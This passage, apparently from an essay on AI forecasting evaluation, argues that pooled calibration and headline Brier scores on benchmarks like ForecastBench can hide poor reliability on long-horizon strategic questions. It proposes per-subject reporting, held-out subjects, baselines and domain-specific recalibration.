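Exactly 80% of the events happen, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, but the strategic forecasts are 16 percentage points too high. The bounded forecasts are only 4 points too low, but there are four times as many of them, so the errors cancel. On the strategic questions, the error adds (0.80 − 0.64)² = 0.0256 to the Brier score, bringing it to 0.256, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

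This penalty is hard to see in the overall Brier score. If the forecaster had said 84% on the bounded questions and 64% on the strategic ones, the overall score would have been 0.154 instead of 0.160.

The error matters more to someone who acts on the forecasts. Suppose a client buys a contract for every 80% forecast, paying 70 cents for each and receiving $1 if the event happens. The client makes $112 on the 800 bounded contracts and loses $12 on the 200 strategic ones. A client who bought only the strategic contracts would lose money, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 forecasts.

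Real errors could cancel in the same way. Le estimates that on Kalshi, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. In a sample of 75-cent contracts that was 30% political and 70% weather, 75% of the events would happen, and the prices would look perfectly calibrated. The political prices were too low, so a pooled check can hide underconfidence as easily as overconfidence.

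### How the mix of questions moves the score

In the next table, the forecaster stays the same and only the share of strategic questions changes. The last column converts the Brier score into ForecastBench's Brier Index (higher is better).

| Strategic share | Events that happened | Apparent error at 80% | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 4 points too low | 0.136 | 63.1 |
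| 10% | 82% | 2 points too low | 0.148 | 61.5 |
| 20% | 80% | None | 0.160 | 60.0 |
| 50% | 74% | 6 points too high | 0.196 | 55.7 |
| 100% | 64% | 16 points too high | 0.256 | 49.4 |

The index falls by almost 14 points although the forecaster's skill within each kind of question never changes.

Published results are just as sensitive to the mix of questions. Tiwari and colleagues report separate scores on nine question sources for forecasts that combine language models with markets, crowds and statistical methods. The Brier score was 0.060 on 1,904 Polymarket questions and 0.241 on 95 questions about share prices. The score over all 4,974 questions was only 0.073 because most questions came from markets and crowds. If each source had counted equally, it would have been about 0.121.

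In that study, the questions from data series made the score worse. Hardly anyone can tell whether a share price will rise, whereas many questions from prediction markets are nearly settled by the time the forecaster sees them. A test with many data-series questions therefore doesn't always overstate a forecaster's skill.

Rare events have little effect on an average score, even when they matter most. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test, scored so that lower is better, in which 50 events each have a 50% chance and 50 each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives each of the others a 50% chance scores 0.125. A second forecaster, who gives every rare event a 5% chance but cuts the error on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and ranks higher, although someone worried about a rare catastrophe should prefer the first.

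ForecastBench adjusts scores for each question's difficulty, but the adjustment is the same for every forecaster, so it can't show whether one forecaster loses more accuracy than the others on strategic questions.

Dominus found a sign of the problem in the market questions. When the market's squared error rises by 1 unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two-thirds of a unit, so forecasters look better relative to the market on questions where the market's error is larger. But the effect is much smaller among the best forecasters. Correcting for it changes the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the mix of market questions probably doesn't explain why AI systems have caught up with them.

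The mix of bounded and strategic questions in a test can also change which forecaster ranks first. Suppose AI system A scores 0.12 on bounded questions and 0.28 on strategic ones, while system B scores 0.14 and 0.22, with lower scores being better. System A ranks first if less than 25% of the questions are strategic, and system B ranks first if more are.

### How well the argument holds up

The claim about what tests contain is true, though some figures exaggerate it. Paleka and colleagues point out that about half the questions in an early ForecastBench collection (3,220 of 6,402) came from ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests. ACLED now supplies only about a tenth of a typical set. But most of the questions scored so far still have short horizons.

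There is also good evidence that some features of strategic questions reduce accuracy. People's skill at forecasting border changes was about two-thirds lower for forecasts 25 years ahead than for forecasts ten years ahead, and AI systems have done badly on conditional forecasts.

AI forecasters may also be less reliable when fast growth suddenly stops, which could one day happen to AI progress. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, language models used early data to forecast 50 simulated epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reduced them. More capable models tended to make worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62 between general ability and accuracy. When growth was linear before the trend changed, the correlation was +0.61. The paper reports a similar pattern for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices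 in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

The researchers chose those three real examples because the trend had broken, which makes any forecaster who follows trends look bad. The pattern was weaker, at about −0.4, in 35 seasons of measles data that they did not choose for this reason. A later study by Lee and colleagues found the opposite in Freeciv, where more capable models made better numerical forecasts at every horizon. We therefore can't assume better models will be worse at strategy.

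The evidence on whether skill carries over to real questions is mixed. In the later study, Lee and colleagues compared models' rankings in their simulated worlds with three rankings on real questions. The correlation was 0.90 with FutureEval and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tested 11 models on Freeciv, reports that its forecasting index matched real-world rankings more closely than general capability.

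General ability may still explain much of the agreement. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for it, the three correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and all three intervals included zero. More importantly, all the real questions in these comparisons came from the usual tests, so even near-perfect agreement between rankings wouldn't show who would be best at forecasting a treaty ten years ahead.

Even a change from one set of short-run questions to another can alter the verdict on a system. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. But according to Jajal and colleagues, the same system did worse than market prices on questions from a busy prediction market. (Combining its forecasts with the prices did better than the prices alone.)

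The argument therefore supports a weaker claim, that a good headline score doesn't show that a forecaster is reliable on strategic questions. Forecasters are probably less reliable on questions with long horizons or hypothetical conditions, but nobody has measured by how much. The 16-point error in the example is invented, and the true figure could be 5 points or 30.

### AI systems also do well on one-off events

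The Forecasting Research Institute notes that one AI system has ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which often concern "novel, one-off events". This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems succeed only on repetitive questions.

Copying market prices can't fully explain such results. Wang and colleagues tested eight recent models on a set of questions that included 54 with a price on Polymarket, and they blocked access to prediction-market sites. On those 54 questions, six of the models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the Brier Index. Without search, all eight did worse than the market, so finding and using public information evidently helped them.

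These results count against the idea that AI forecasters need a long series of similar cases. But that test had only 54 questions, and the typical horizon was only about two months. An election in two months may have no close precedent, but a forecaster can read polls, candidates' statements and recent news. None of that exists yet for an election in 2040. Success on one-off events is therefore better evidence that AI systems can cope with scarce precedents than that they can cope with long horizons or with choices nobody has made yet.

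### Human advisers have the same problem

Superforecasters also earned their reputations on questions that settled within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that short-run accuracy was almost no help in deciding whose long-run beliefs to trust. A government that ignores AI forecasts of strategic events must still rely on human judgment, and the people it consults will probably also lack a record of forecasting such events.

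For choosing between advisers, relative reliability matters more than absolute reliability. If an AI forecaster's and a superforecaster's strategic forecasts of 80% both come true only 64% of the time, the AI is no worse an adviser, though nobody should take either one's 80% literally. Paleka and colleagues similarly note that public benchmarks are mainly for ranking models, and that some flaws in a test may not change the ranking.

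AI systems' rank against humans is reliable only if both lose similar amounts of accuracy when the questions change, and there are signs that they might not. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, even after matching them on ordinary ones. Good Judgment says that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, but it calls the sample small and has a commercial interest in the answer.

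### Unreliable forecasts can be too cautious

Most past errors about AI progress were underestimates, including the 5% chance that top human and AI forecasters gave to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. So even if AI forecasts of strategic events are unreliable, that isn't a reason to conclude that the dangers of AI are smaller or further off than the forecasts suggest.

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 20 rapid advances in AI, and six of them happen. Its probabilities implied about two, so its record shows poor calibration. The forecaster was unreliable because its probabilities for these advances were too low, and a government that relied on it would have prepared too little.

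No single correction fixes such errors, even within one set of experiments. Models in Lee and colleagues' simulated cities overestimated the probability of rare disasters, while models in Freeciv set the upper end of their numerical ranges too low. Lowering every alarming forecast would have improved some and made others worse.

### Results by subject and horizon

The simplest way to look for a gap is to publish separate results for each subject and horizon, as Paleka and colleagues recommend. Le does this for market prices, with six subjects and nine horizons. Wang and colleagues give results for nine subjects, but some have as few as 13 questions, and they don't report long horizons separately.

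Reporting results separately by subject, horizon and probability requires many more questions. In the example with 1,000 forecasts, a tester would need about 55 independent strategic forecasts of 80% to have an 80% chance of detecting the 16-point error. A table with six subjects, four horizons and five levels of probability has 120 cells, so it would need roughly 6,600 settled forecasts. ForecastBench asks that many questions in about six months, but few of them are strategic. For the longest horizons, the main obstacle is waiting years for the questions to settle.

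Each cell should also include calibration, because forecasters with similar overall scores can be calibrated differently. In Wang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra finished within one point of each other on the Brier Index, but their average calibration errors were 0.110 and 0.058, respectively.

Some questions should ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. *Is Capability a Liability?* found that more capable models made worse numerical forecasts but better yes/no forecasts about long-range outcomes in Freeciv. When the researchers converted the same numerical forecasts into yes/no ones, more capable models again looked better. If a model forecasts a treasury of a million coins and the result is 1,100, a yes/no question about whether it will exceed 1,000 doesn't penalise the error, but a score for the whole range does. The Forecasting Research Institute planned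 to add range questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. They take little more effort to ask than yes/no questions.

### Holding out whole subjects

Developers usually test a forecaster on events it did not see in training. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained an agent on 1,028 events and tested it on 230 others. Chandak and colleagues went further by taking their test questions from news outlets not used for training. Both methods prevent a model from memorising the answers, but the training and test questions can still cover the same subjects, such as elections.

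To test transfer, a developer could train one version of a model without questions about geopolitics and another on the same number of questions from all subjects, then give both the same geopolitical questions. Researchers used this design in the cyclone experiment when they removed strong storms from a weather model's training data. If the two versions did equally well, the skill would not depend on training in geopolitics.

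Developers would also have to keep the subject out of tuning, which includes choosing instructions, search methods and ways of combining answers. If they pick the version that does best on geopolitical questions, geopolitics is no longer a new subject for the system.

This design takes a lot of computation because each subject needs its own training run, so nine subjects would take nine runs plus the comparison versions. A language model has also already read about wars and elections in its general training, so the test can only show whether *forecasting practice* in other subjects carries over. None of the language-model studies described here has held out a whole subject in this way.

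Jajal and colleagues tested general models on a specialised subject, company takeovers, and found that none beat probabilities derived from share prices. The test required data on 1,648 deals over four years, and building the system itself took months of work with specialists. A similar dataset on AI treaties would contain almost no cases.

### Trends and market prices as baselines

A forecaster's score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a simple method, such as extending the trend in a data series or copying a market price. Dominus proposes that ForecastBench mark on its leaderboard the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. This would take almost no work, because the benchmark already has the data.

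Lee and colleagues' epidemic simulator shows why the choice of baseline matters. Nineteen of 24 models beat a forecast based on the average growth of other outbreaks, but only seven beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report. Anyone who saw only the easier comparison would have thought most models understood epidemics well.

Tiwari and colleagues found that language models added about half as much to an existing forecast if they saw it before making their own. Testers who want to know what a model adds should therefore collect its forecast before showing it the existing one.

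Strategic questions often have no market price or useful data series to compare forecasts against. Testers can still compare them against a forecast of "nothing will change", which is hard to beat over short periods. But if a test contains only a few events, a forecaster who predicts no change may get the best score without learning anything about AI strategy.

### Correcting forecasts in a new domain

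If events that a forecaster calls 80% likely happen 84% of the time, a user can correct the forecasts. This recalibration works well when the user has past results from the same domain. For strategic forecasts, users need to know whether a correction learned in one domain helps in another.

In the example with 1,000 forecasts, a correction based on the bounded questions makes the strategic forecasts worse. The user learns from the bounded questions to raise 80% to 84%, but only 64% of the strategic events happen. The correction therefore increases the error on the strategic questions from 16 points to 20 and the extra Brier score from 0.0256 to 0.04.

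Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had AI models give the probability that an answer was correct, and tested corrections to those probabilities across eight subjects, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Corrections fitted in one subject and applied to another did harm in 34% of cases. A simpler correction, fitted on 16 examples from the new subject, did harm in 9%. A few examples from the new subject therefore seem to help more than many from a different one, although the two methods also differ in other ways, and judging answers is not the same as forecasting.

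Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in overall accuracy between two subjects was a weak guide to whether a correction would transfer from one to the other. They also proved that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without either results from that domain or further assumptions. Suppose a forecaster says 80% in two worlds that look identical, but the events happen 30% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Any correction chosen in advance will be at least 25 points off in one of them.

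*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes the same limit for predictions of biological experiments. The paper's correction requires representative past results from the same field, so it can't be used for a new kind of experiment.

Recalibrating forecasts on strategic questions is therefore only as hard as obtaining settled examples. Sixteen settled strategic forecasts of 80% would give a rough estimate of how often such forecasts come true, with a typical error of about 12 percentage points if the true rate is 64%. That would often be enough to show that 80% is too high. Old questions, such as whether a country would acquire nuclear weapons by 2022, are of little use for recalibrating AI systems that already know the answers. Researchers can start recording new forecasts now, but ten-year forecasts won't settle until 2036.
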